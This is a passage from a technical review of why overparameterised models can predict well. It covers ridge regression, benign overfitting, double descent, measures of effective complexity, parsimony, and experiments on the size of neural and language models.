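The two matrix formulas show that the new predictors act almost like a ridge penalty. They are so many and so weak that their chance correlations almost cancel, so they add close to 1,000 times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. A ridge penalty of 1,000 adds exactly that. Hastie and colleagues trace this argument to work by Webb and by Bishop in the 1990s. The resulting model has 1,001,000 parameters but predicts no better than a ridge regression with 1,000 parameters, so the extra parameters were unnecessary.

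Extra predictors can also add information when the outcome depends on only a few variables. Hastie and colleagues study a case in which those variables are hidden. Their simulations use 20 hidden variables, and the analyst has only noisy measurements of them, each containing as much error as information. Combining many measurements averages out the error. Even with unlimited observations, 20 measurements would leave half of the variance due to the hidden variables unpredictable, while 400 would leave about 5% and 4,000 about 0.5%.

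In this setting, the error of minimum-norm regression keeps falling as predictors are added beyond the interpolation point. When there are very many predictors, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero, so interpolating the data gives the best predictions within ridge regression, even if the outcomes contain some noise. The predictive model needs far more coefficients than the true model only because nobody measured the hidden variables directly. If they had been measured, 20 coefficients would be enough.

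Very large models have less of an advantage when each new predictor carries less signal than the one before. Minimum-norm regression may still predict best with more predictors than observations, provided the signal is larger than the noise. But in Hastie and colleagues' example, ridge regression with a tuned penalty predicted best with about as many predictors as observations, so part of the apparent benefit of a very large model came from minimum-norm regression's lack of a penalty.

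### Dropping predictors or shrinking them

When data are scarce, an analyst can't reliably estimate many coefficients without some constraint. The analyst can drop most predictors and estimate the remaining coefficients freely, or keep all the predictors and shrink every coefficient. The success of large models is therefore compatible with the case for small ones.

Whether it is better to keep all the predictors or select a few depends on how the signal is spread. Suppose that only ten of the 1,000 predictors have nonzero coefficients, of about 0.32 each. Tuned ridge regression on all 1,000 still has an excess error of 0.78, because its error depends only on the total signal when the predictors are uncorrelated. Least squares on the right ten has an excess error of 0.02. The analyst would have a good chance of finding those ten, since each effect is about five standard errors from zero in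 a simple regression. No selection rule could have found such a small set in the original example, because every predictor had an effect and each effect was only half a standard error in size.

Knowledge about the coefficients can also constrain a model. If all 1,000 effects were positive and the analyst knew that they were equal, the model would need only one weight on the sum of the predictors, as in the unit-weighted models that Dawes studied, and the excess error would be about 0.002. The good predictor in the original example needs 1,000 coefficients because the analyst doesn't know the sign of each effect.

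A predictor may therefore need more parameters than observations for two reasons. The true model may itself have many parameters relative to the sample size, as with the thousand small effects, and any model that omits some of them loses the predictive information they carry. Or the predictor may need more parameters than the true model because the additional ones make up for something the analyst lacks, such as direct measurements of the hidden variables.

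### Random features

An analyst may also not know the right functional form. *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) studies random feature regression, which copes with this by generating many random functions of the inputs and using their outputs as predictors in a ridge regression. For an image, one such function might be a random weighted sum of the pixels, with negative results set to zero. The method amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values.

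Simon and colleagues proved that, with the best ridge penalty, adding random features never increases the expected error, and strictly reduces it if the features can learn any part of the target. This also holds for simple targets, so even if the true relation has only a few parameters, the best random feature model has infinitely many.

Adding random features can improve prediction, even though adding a thousand useless predictors made tuned ridge worse. Those predictors had nothing to do with the outcome, whereas each random feature is another draw from the same source and carries information about the same inputs. As the number of random features grows, the regression approaches a fixed method, kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new case from its similarity to the training cases. With fewer features, the approximation to that method is noisier.

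The proof's weak point is a formula for the error that Simon and colleagues derived non-rigorously, by treating the features as if they were normally distributed. In their tests, the formula closely matched the error on synthetic data and on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The theorem also compares random feature models only with one another. Someone who knew the correct small equation might predict better with it, so the advantage of size applies to a learner that has nothing better than random features.

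### Harmless and obligatory overfitting

The results so far concern the number of parameters, which is a separate issue from how closely a large model should fit its training data. Many large models fit the data almost exactly, which ought to make their predictions worse if the data contain noise.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions under which minimum-norm regression can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The conditions concern the effective rank of the predictors, which is roughly the number of directions over which their variance is spread. The overall effective rank must be small compared with the number of observations, so that the sample is large enough to learn the signal in the strongest directions. There must also be many weaker directions, whose own effective rank is large compared with the number of observations.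 The model uses these weak directions to fit the noise, which does little harm to its predictions on new data.

The million weak predictors in the earlier example formed such a tail, so interpolation predicted no worse than tuned ridge. The example failed the other condition because its signal was spread evenly over 1,000 directions and there were only 500 observations, so its excess error was still high.

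The conditions also depend on the fitting rule and the type of data. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) examines rules that minimise other measures of coefficient size. It finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are normally distributed, even for the well-studied rule that minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

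Benign overfitting means interpolation, or fitting the training data exactly, barely worsens a model's predictions. Simon and colleagues contrast it with "obligatory overfitting", where a model that does not fit the training data closely must predict worse.

Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, proved a result of this stronger kind for linear regression with more predictors than observations. They calculated the lowest prediction error possible when the training error must be at least a given amount. If the noise variance σ² is small, the best predictor has a training error of order σ⁴, far below the noise variance. Methods whose training error exceeds some multiple of σ⁴ have extra prediction error at least proportional to their training error.

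For example, when the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and there are twice as many predictors as observations, the best predictor's training error is about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. A penalty strong enough to avoid fitting the noise would also suppress signal, which would harm prediction more because the signal is much larger. When the noise variance is 1, as in the thousand-effect example, there is less reason to fit the data so closely. Tuned ridge regression then has a training error of about 0.56, which is still below the noise variance.

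Neither case requires exact interpolation. In the low-noise example, minimum-norm regression has an excess error of 0.5100 and tuned ridge regression 0.5096. Both miss about half the signal, because even noise-free observations would reveal only half the directions.

The theorem assumes that the true coefficients have no preferred direction, so the signal is spread over all of them on average. It covers methods whose estimates are linear in the outcomes, such as ridge regression, and extends to practically any method if the coefficients and the noise are normally distributed. Its bounds are not useful when the predictors have extremely unequal variances, as in many kernel methods. Cheng and colleagues suggest that low noise may help explain why interpolation works on popular image benchmarks, whose creators often leave out images if annotators disagreed about the labels.

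Simon and colleagues' second theorem covers some of the kernel methods that Cheng and colleagues' bounds do not reach. A kernel method breaks the target function into components and learns some more readily than others. Suppose that the readiness falls as i^(−α) for the i-th component, and that the target's signal falls as i^(−β). As the sample grows, the best training error becomes a vanishing fraction of the test error if and only if

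relative noise ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1))

Relative noise is the noise variance divided by the test error there would be with no noise and no penalty. If α = 1.5 and β = 2, the limit is about 0.67. A larger β means an easier target, because more of its signal lies in the components that the method learns first. If β is less than α, the limit is negative, so exact fitting is not the best choice even without noise. The best training error in this model is still always below the test error.

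In the theorem, the noise shrinks as the sample grows, at the same rate as the part of the signal not yet learned. If the noise stayed constant, it would eventually be much larger than that part, and strong regularisation would predict best. The theorem's lower bound on the harm from underfitting is also small. With α = 1.5, a method whose training error is a quarter of its test error predicts at least 3% worse than the best method.

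To test the theory, Simon and colleagues ran kernel regressions on three image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. In each, the best results came with a training error close to zero. When they added noise to the labels, the best results came with a higher training error, as the theory predicts. The original collections seemed to have almost no noise, so these experiments support obligatory overfitting for clean data but give little reason to expect it in noisy fields such as psychology.

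### How large a model must be to fit noise safely

Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss*, connected close fitting to the number of parameters. Suppose the noise variance is at least σ², and a linear model's training error is at most a fraction τ of σ², with τ below 1. Its expected excess error is then at least

σ² × (n/p) × (1 − √τ)²

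Suppose the analyst wants an excess error of at most 1% of the noise. A model that fits the data exactly (τ = 0) then needs at least 100 parameters per observation. A model whose training error is 25% of the noise needs at least 25 parameters per observation, and one whose training error is 81% of the noise needs at least one.

More parameters than observations can be needed because the extra parameters dilute noise, as in the single-observation example. When a model fits noise, the noise changes its coefficients and therefore its predictions for new cases. The effect on those predictions is small enough only if the noise is spread across many directions.

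This theorem assumes much less than the others. It holds for any method that produces a linear model, even one that is given the true coefficients, and for practically any distribution of the data. It does require that the outcome have finite variance and that the predictors not be redundant in the sample. "Linear" means linear in the parameters, so the theorem covers random feature regression.

The bound gives only a necessary condition, so a large model may still predict badly. The bound also vanishes once the training error reaches the noise level. Least squares with 1,000 predictors and 100,000 observations has a training error close to that level, so it can predict well with few parameters. Ghosh and Belkin rule out a model that combines training error far below the noise level, few parameters per observation, and almost perfect prediction.

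Ghosh and Belkin point out that heavy overparameterisation is unavoidable in settings where good prediction requires near-interpolation, such as the one Cheng and colleagues studied. This would be the most direct argument that good prediction needs large models, but the two theorems use different measures of success. Cheng and colleagues compare a method with the best possible result from the available data, while Ghosh and Belkin compare it with the true regression function. In the low-noise example, the best possible predictor has an excess error of 0.51, whereas Ghosh and Belkin's bound requires only that this error exceed about 0.004. The combined argument holds only when the sample is informative enough for some method to come close to the true regression function.

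All these theorems concern models that are linear in their parameters. Hastie and colleagues explain that some very large neural networks behave almost linearly in their parameters, because training hardly changes their weights. The theorems do not directly apply to networks that learn their own features during training.

### Rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason for close fitting that does not depend on a linear model. The argument concerns classification, such as naming the object in a photograph. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from different angles and distances. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so even a large data set contains some only once.

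Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from a particular subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about one in n of all cases, others like it will probably turn up later, and memorising the example's label will help predict them. If the subpopulation is so rare that it will hardly ever recur, memorising the label is pointless but does little harm. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise both kinds to avoid losing accuracy on the useful ones.

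In Feldman's definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to do so after training without it. His main theorem is that a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus a fixed amount for each example it fails to fit. That amount is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the sample.

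He works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Each of these that a learner does not fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples, so a learner that fits none of them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15%.

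Feldman's result assumes that the learner cannot infer a rare subpopulation's label from the other subpopulations, since it would then have no need to memorise. It also assumes that memorising one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman extends the argument to data with some wrong labels. Memorising a label that might be wrong is still worthwhile if the example is the only one of its kind in the data and the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. Memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary when the data contain many similar ones, and it can make predictions worse.

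As evidence, Feldman points to differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model. In one comparison he cites, private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, while ordinary training of the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8%. This fits his theory, but private training also adds random noise, which could cause part of the drop in accuracy.

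The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later studies of image and language data have supported Feldman's model. It adds that memorisation can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

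A model with a fixed set of parameters must store the information it memorises in those parameters, so the capacity it needs grows with the number of rare cases it must memorise. Feldman's theorem sets no minimum number of parameters, however, and a nearest-neighbour method memorises every label without fitting any. It stores the whole data set and gives each new case the label of the most similar training example.

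## Whether overparameterised models are really complex

In the earlier example, a regression with 1,001,000 parameters made almost the same predictions for new cases as a ridge regression with 1,000. Some statisticians and machine-learning researchers conclude from such results that overparameterised models predict well because, despite their many parameters, they are simple in the way that matters for prediction. If they are right, the success of very large models is no reason to stop preferring simple ones. To support this argument, these researchers need a better measure of complexity than the number of parameters.

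### Efron's degrees of freedom

Effective complexity is how flexibly a fitted model responds to data. The classical way to measure it, which Bradley Efron developed in the 1980s, is to imagine repeating a study with the same n inputs but fresh noise in the outcomes. If the model is flexible, its fitted value for each case follows that case's outcome closely. If it is rigid, the fitted value hardly moves. Efron's degrees of freedom add up this dependence over the sample:

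df = (1/σ²) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here σ² is the noise variance, ŷᵢ is the fitted value for case i, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together.

A model that predicts the sample mean for everyone has one degree of freedom, because raising one outcome by 1 raises its own fitted value by 1/n, and these increases sum to 1 over the n cases. Least squares with p predictors has p degrees of freedom, so the measure agrees with the parameter count. Ridge regression has fewer, because its penalty makes each fitted value respond less to its own outcome.

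The degrees of freedom also show how far the training error understates the expected error on new outcomes at the same inputs. The gap is 2σ²/n for each degree of freedom. In regression with a known noise variance, AIC's penalty of 2k corrects for exactly this gap.

Efron's measure gives every interpolating model the same degrees of freedom. Each fitted value equals its outcome, so each case contributes 1 and the total is n, the number of cases. A smooth curve through 100 noisy points and a wildly oscillating one therefore both have 100 degrees of freedom. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) traces the problem to the use of the same inputs for fitting and testing. The two curves differ only between the training points, and Efron's measure uses only the fitted values at those points.

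### Measuring complexity at new inputs

Patil and colleagues instead use the gap between a model's training error and its error on new cases with new inputs. They compare this gap with that of a reference model, which is least squares on d normally distributed predictors that contain all the signal. The reference model's gap is

σ² × (d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

A model's effective complexity is the value of d at which the two gaps are equal. Every model, however large, therefore corresponds to a regression with fewer predictors than observations.

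The full version of the measure uses the real outcomes, so bias can add to the gap. The noise-only version trains and tests the model on pure noise, which isolates its tendency to overfit. The table applies their large-sample formulas to the earlier example of 500 observations and a thousand small effects.

| Model | Parameters | Excess error | Efron's measure | New measure, full | New measure, noise only |
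|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ridge | 1,000 | 0.78 | 219 | 219 | 155 |
| Minimum norm | 1,000 | 1.50 | 500 | 325 | 293 |
| Minimum norm with a million weak predictors added | 1,001,000 | 0.78 | 500 | 276 | 205 |

The largest model is less complex than the minimum-norm model with 1,000 parameters on both versions of the new measure. It is still more complex than tuned ridge because it also fits the noise in the training data, although the two make nearly the same predictions for new cases.

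For their main illustration, Patil and colleagues simulated 100 observations of an outcome that depended on 300 features. The signal had a linear part, with 6.25 times the variance of the noise, and a nonlinear part that no linear model could capture. They ranked the features by the size of their true coefficients and used the first p, for p from 1 to 300. They fitted least squares up to 100 features and the minimum-norm solution beyond that.

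Averaged over 500 simulated data sets, the prediction error showed double descent, and the best predictor had more features than observations. Efron's measure rose to 100 and stayed there. The noise-only measure fell as p increased beyond 100, and the best predictor had relatively low complexity. For uncorrelated features, the large-sample formula gives values of about 70 with 150 features and 50 with 300. (The simulated features were weakly correlated.)

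The ranking gave the small models the most useful features, so it did not favour the large models. But the comparison left out tuned ridge regression, which might have predicted better than any of these models.

An interpolating model's effective complexity is also "low" only in relative terms. The model has no training error, and its error on new cases is at least the noise, σ², so the gap between the two is at least σ². That corresponds to an effective complexity of at least 38% of n, even if the model's predictions are almost perfect.

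The full version of the measure cannot explain why one interpolating model predicts better than another. With no training error, the gap equals the prediction error, so calling one of these models less complex only restates that it predicts better. The noise-only version avoids this circularity because it does not use the real outcomes.

A model's score also does not mean that a regression with that many predictors could replace it. Tuned ridge scores 219 in the table. Least squares on any 219 of the 1,000 predictors would overfit to the same degree, but its excess error would be about 2.2, compared with 0.78 for ridge. The reference regression's d predictors contain all the signal, and no set of 219 predictors in the example does.

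The model that predicts best can be more complex than its competitors. In simulations with 200 observations and 100 predictors, Patil and colleagues compared ridge regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and nearest-neighbour prediction, each tuned to predict as well as possible. When the true relation was linear, ridge regression predicted best but was much more complex than nearest neighbours. When the data suited random forests, the forest predicted best and was the most complex of the three.

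### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

If complexity does not grow with the parameter count, we need another description of double descent. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the decision trees, boosting and linear regressions in which Belkin and colleagues (2019) had reported the pattern. In each case, they found that the second descent began exactly where the way of adding parameters changed.

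Belkin and colleagues first allowed a single decision tree more and more leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training cases, so they then added parameters by averaging over more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, but varied the size and the number of trees separately. When they let a fixed number of trees grow, error followed the usual U-shape or levelled off. Adding trees of a fixed size reduced the error until it levelled off. The double-descent curve appeared only when they added leaves first and then trees, and they could move or remove its peak by switching to trees earlier.

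The boosting experiment had the same structure. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Belkin and colleagues did this until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several boosted models.

Linear regression is harder to separate in this way, since the only obvious way to add parameters is to add features. Curth and colleagues prove that when the number of features exceeds the number of observations, n, minimum-norm regression makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step finds n directions in which the inputs vary, without using the outcomes. The second fits one coefficient to each direction by ordinary least squares. Features beyond the n-th improve the directions but add no fitted coefficients. By controlling the two steps separately, Curth and colleagues could produce several peaks, including some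 at parameter counts above n.

This explains how adding features can reduce error without making the fit more flexible. The extra features are still needed, because each direction combines all of them. In the earlier example with 20 hidden variables, an analyst who kept only as many noisy measurements as there were observations would lose the benefit of averaging over the rest, however many coefficients they fitted.

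Curth and colleagues also propose a measure of the effective number of parameters a model uses at new inputs, and report that the double-descent curves become roughly U-shaped when they plot error against this measure. They limit these claims to methods other than deep learning. In deep networks, the training procedure favours some solutions over others, but researchers have had trouble identifying which kind of simplicity it favours. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) called this "a challenging puzzle".

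### Large models with a preference for simple solutions

Bayesian statisticians defended large models well before anyone discussed double descent. Before seeing the data, a Bayesian analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution that represents how plausible different parameter values are. Radford Neal argued in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996) that, with a suitable prior, there is no statistical reason to make a network smaller when data are scarce. If a simple model beats a complex one on a complex problem, Neal advised building a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed. Andrew Gelman agreed in a 2004 blog post, "Against parsimony", writing that he often used simple models because they were easier to fit and understand, but did not think they were better.

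The advice worked in the example with a thousand small effects. Predicting the mean beat minimum-norm regression, but ridge regression kept every predictor and beat both. Ridge amounts to a prior that favours small coefficients, and that prior has to suit the problem. When only ten of the predictors mattered, ridge did much worse than least squares on those ten.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, generalises this idea. He recommends a "soft inductive bias", which means allowing a very wide range of solutions but preferring the simpler ones among those that fit the data. His standard example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted by minimising

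misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 512 times as much as an equal coefficient on x. The fit therefore uses high powers only when the data strongly call for them.

Wilson compared this kind of penalised 15th-degree polynomial with an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial and a quadratic on three simulated problems, using training sets of different sizes. On average over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as the others at every size. The experiment supports combining a flexible model with a penalty, but three problems are too few to show that one penalty suits most data.

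The choice of prior can determine whether a large model looks good. Wilson discusses an example from a standard 2006 textbook, where a Bayesian comparison favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes this result to a prior that treats all coefficients alike. He argues that the same comparison could favour a polynomial of any degree, however high, under a prior in which coefficients tend to shrink as the power rises.

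Soft preferences can also replace hard constraints. Some properties of a molecule do not change when it rotates, and a designer can build that symmetry into a network or merely favour it. According to Wilson, networks that favoured the symmetry often did as well as those that had it built in, and they did much better when the symmetry was approximate or absent.

To make the argument precise, Wilson uses an old bound on prediction error. Suppose that a model's error on each case lies between 0 and 1, and that a coding scheme fixed in advance can store the fitted model in C bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training cases,

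expected error ≤ training error + √[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. If a model compresses to 8,000 bits and has 50,000 training cases, its expected error is at most 24 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. With a million cases, the gap is at most about 5 points. A model with a million parameters that needs 32 bits for each gets no useful guarantee from 50,000 cases. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind even for models with billions of parameters.

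The bound penalises a fitted model that has used many bits to fit noise, but not a class of models for being able to fit it. In Feldman's example, memorising the labels of about 17% of the 50,000 training cases improved prediction. With ten equally common classes, storing those labels takes at least 28,000 bits if nothing else in the data predicts them. The bound then allows an error about 44 percentage points above the training error. A model can therefore predict well partly because it has stored a great deal, and a bound based on its compressed size will not show that it predicts well.

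### Two kinds of parsimony

A preference for simplicity is usually called Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher who warned against assuming more than necessary. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish two versions of it. Parsimony by constraints favours models that can accommodate few patterns of data. The assumption that an untested drug has no effect is parsimonious in this sense, because it allows only one outcome. Parsimony by components favours models with few meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or mechanisms.

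Models with more parts are often more flexible, since adding a variable to a regression usually lets it fit more patterns. But quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, has many components and makes extremely precise predictions. Conversely, a nonlinear formula with one adjustable parameter can trace almost any shape, even the outline of an elephant.

The objection to counting parameters is that the count doesn't measure how tightly a model is constrained. A regression on thousands of features may respond only weakly to noise, but it still has thousands of features. So when researchers find low effective complexity in a large model, their finding supports parsimony in the sense of tight constraints, but not in the sense of few components.

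Dubova and colleagues argue that complex models are sometimes essential to science. They cite models that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and climate forecasts that combine dozens of models from different research groups. They also argue that leaving out relevant variables can distort an explanation. For example, the estimated relation between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box can be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the analysis includes the number and weight of the pieces. This example is a good reason to include those two variables, but adding them does not make a model overparameterised.

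They also concede that simple models sometimes predict as well as complex ones. They find little evidence that complex models do better than models with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will be convicted again or how children in fragile families will fare.

To support the claim that very large models can predict well, Dubova and colleagues show four polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve. The straight line and the degree-20 polynomial predict badly, while the cubic and the degree-1,000 polynomial predict well. A model with many parameters can therefore still predict well. The example doesn't show that the larger model is better, because the cubic, which has the form of the true equation, also predicts well with only four coefficients.

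Dubova and colleagues are closer to Wilson than their title suggests. They attribute the success of overparameterised models partly to the fitting procedure, which favours solutions that predict well, and suggest judging the parsimony of the whole modelling process instead of the model alone. The remaining disagreement is largely about terminology, since Dubova and colleagues call a model complex if its equation could fit many patterns, while Wilson calls the fitted result simple if it has a short description.

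### Recovery and interpretability

The objection preserves a form of Ockham's razor for prediction, in which a penalty, a prior or averaging over many trees can limit a model's effective complexity, as using few parameters would. But this gives no reason to believe that the world has few causes, or that a model with low effective complexity includes the right ones.

The tuned ridge regression in the table overfits no more than a correct regression with 219 predictors would, yet many of its coefficients have the wrong sign. Patil and colleagues report a similar failure with the lasso, in a simulation with 200 observations and 300 features, 100 of which had an effect. When the lasso selected about 100 features, they included only about half of those with an effect, although its noise-only complexity was below the number selected. With the same number of observations but only 30 features, ten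 of which had an effect, the lasso soon selected nearly all ten.

Effective complexity is also a poor guide to interpretability. It summarises a fitted model's response to data in a single number, and a score of 219 does not mean that there are 219 things for a person to examine. The directions that minimum-norm regression uses are mixtures of every feature, so they may be harder to understand than the features themselves.

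Dubova and colleagues doubt that a model with few components is necessarily easy to understand. Researchers have intensively studied neural networks with only two neurons because these can behave in so many ways. By contrast, one model of working memory contains thousands of simulated neurons, but scientists can understand it at the level of brain areas.

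## Controlled experiments on model size and limited data

Most theorems about large models do not apply to networks that learn their own features, so the evidence about those networks comes mainly from experiments. Researchers change the labels, the number of parameters or the amount of training data, then measure the error on new cases.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image-recognition networks can memorise their training data. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same settings. Random labels are unrelated to the photographs, so accuracy on new photographs can't be better than chance (10%). The table gives their results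 without explicit regularisation.

| Network | Parameters | New photographs, true labels | Training photographs, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

All four networks have more than 20 parameters per photograph and can memorise almost any set of labels. Yet Inception, trained on the true labels, classified 86% of new photographs correctly. Random cropping of the photographs and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training much as a ridge penalty does, raised this only to 89%, so explicit regularisation was not the main reason for its accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily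 with the share of random labels.

Parameter count does not explain the differences in accuracy either. The network with three hidden layers has more parameters than Inception but is 33 percentage points less accurate. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and this design suits photographs.

These results rule out the argument that large networks are simple because their training procedure can produce only simple models. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, such a procedure would have had a high training error on random labels, and these networks had almost none. The results don't rule out Wilson's version of the argument, in which a procedure may favour simple solutions when the data allow them and still reach complicated ones when they don't. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size of any one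 network, so they did not test whether a larger network predicts better.

### The peak in test error

In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) fitted random feature models of different sizes to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They fitted the models without a regularisation penalty and used the minimum-norm solution wherever several models fitted the data exactly. As they added features, test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits at all. Beyond the peak, the error fell below its earlier minimum. The kernel method that these models approximate predicted best.

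Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The peak came near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, because the network has to fit ten outputs for each digit. A model with several outputs can therefore have more parameters than observations and still be too small to interpolate. By the same reasoning, they suggested that a collection of a million photographs in a thousand classes might require a billion parameters. That estimate is probably too high, since Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to such a collection, and a larger version of Inception with far fewer parameters fitted 95% of them.

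Wilson notes that researchers had described double descent about three decades earlier. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why it attracted little attention. Classical studies of linear models usually used a small, fixed set of inputs, and studies of more flexible models almost always used regularisation, which can hide the peak. The peak is also narrow, so an experiment with only a few model sizes can miss it.

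Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in modern networks. In one experiment they made 15% of the labels in CIFAR-10 wrong, then trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, that differed only in width. They trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error fell, rose and fell again as the networks became wider. With the original labels, the peak shrank to a plateau on CIFAR-10, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, a similar image collection with 100 classes.

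They offer an intuition similar to the explanation for linear regression. A network barely large enough to fit the training data has essentially one way of doing so, whereas a larger network has many, and training can find one where fitting the noise does less harm to predictions on new data.

Nakkiran and colleagues also proposed that the peak depends on both the training procedure and the number of parameters. They define a procedure's "effective model complexity" as the largest number of training cases that it can fit almost perfectly. This differs from the measures of effective complexity described earlier. The peak should occur where effective model complexity is close to the sample size. Longer training raises this complexity, and in their experiments with noisy labels, the test error of a single large network fell, rose and fell again during training. They call the general claim a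 hypothesis because they cannot yet say how far from the peak a model must be for more complexity to help.

### When more data make predictions worse

Fitting a larger sample requires a larger model, so adding data moves the peak in test error towards larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation networks of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 German–English examples. The larger sample usually gave better predictions, but at some model sizes the network trained on 4.5 times as much data did worse.

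*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in a model with a fixed number of inputs. In the earlier example with a thousand small effects, the formulas of Hastie and colleagues imply that increasing the sample from 500 to 900 observations would raise the excess error of minimum-norm regression from 1.5 to 9.1, because the sample size would then be close to the number of predictors. With tuned ridge regression, the same extra data would reduce the error from 0.78 to about 0.65, so the new observations are informative but minimum-norm regression uses them badly.

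Early stopping also shrinks the peak. Training ends once the error on held-out data stops improving, before the model fits the last of the noise. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this helps only models near the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image-recognition transformers improve with size, possibly because such precautions are routine. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concludes that larger models trained with early stopping will usually beat smaller ones if there are enough labelled images and few wrong labels.

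The peak therefore results largely from fitting noisy data without enough regularisation, and its disappearance is only weak evidence about which model size is best. Finding the best size requires experiments in which models of every size are well regularised.

### Language models with a fixed supply of text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives the right token about 10% more probability on a typical prediction. Developers usually have enough text to train on each passage only once, but computing power is growing faster than the supply of text.

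Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, simulated a shortage of data by training on only 200 million tokens of web text. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, making several passes through the text. The largest model had seven parameters per training token.

The researchers first used the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned only the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each model size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters then predicted worse than the one with 600 million. When they also tuned the weight decay, the loss fell with every increase in size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. Both comparisons used the same model sizes and data, so this is good evidence that too little regularisation caused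 the largest model's poor result.

Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. The table compares the losses on held-out text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with customary weight decay | 3.75 |
| Single model, 300 million parameters, tuned | 3.57 |
| Single tuned model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
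| Eight models of 300 million parameters each | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

The extrapolated figures are less certain than the others. The value of 3.43 comes from a curve with three adjustable constants fitted to only four model sizes, although it varied by no more than 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. The same curve gives about 3.47 for the largest model they trained. The improvements in loss came with better scores on three multiple-choice tests, which Kim and colleagues did not use until they had chosen their methods. Averaged across these tests, the best ensemble beat the best model with standard weight decay by 9 percentage points.

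In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with half as much text. They trained models with between 72 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay reduced the loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42.

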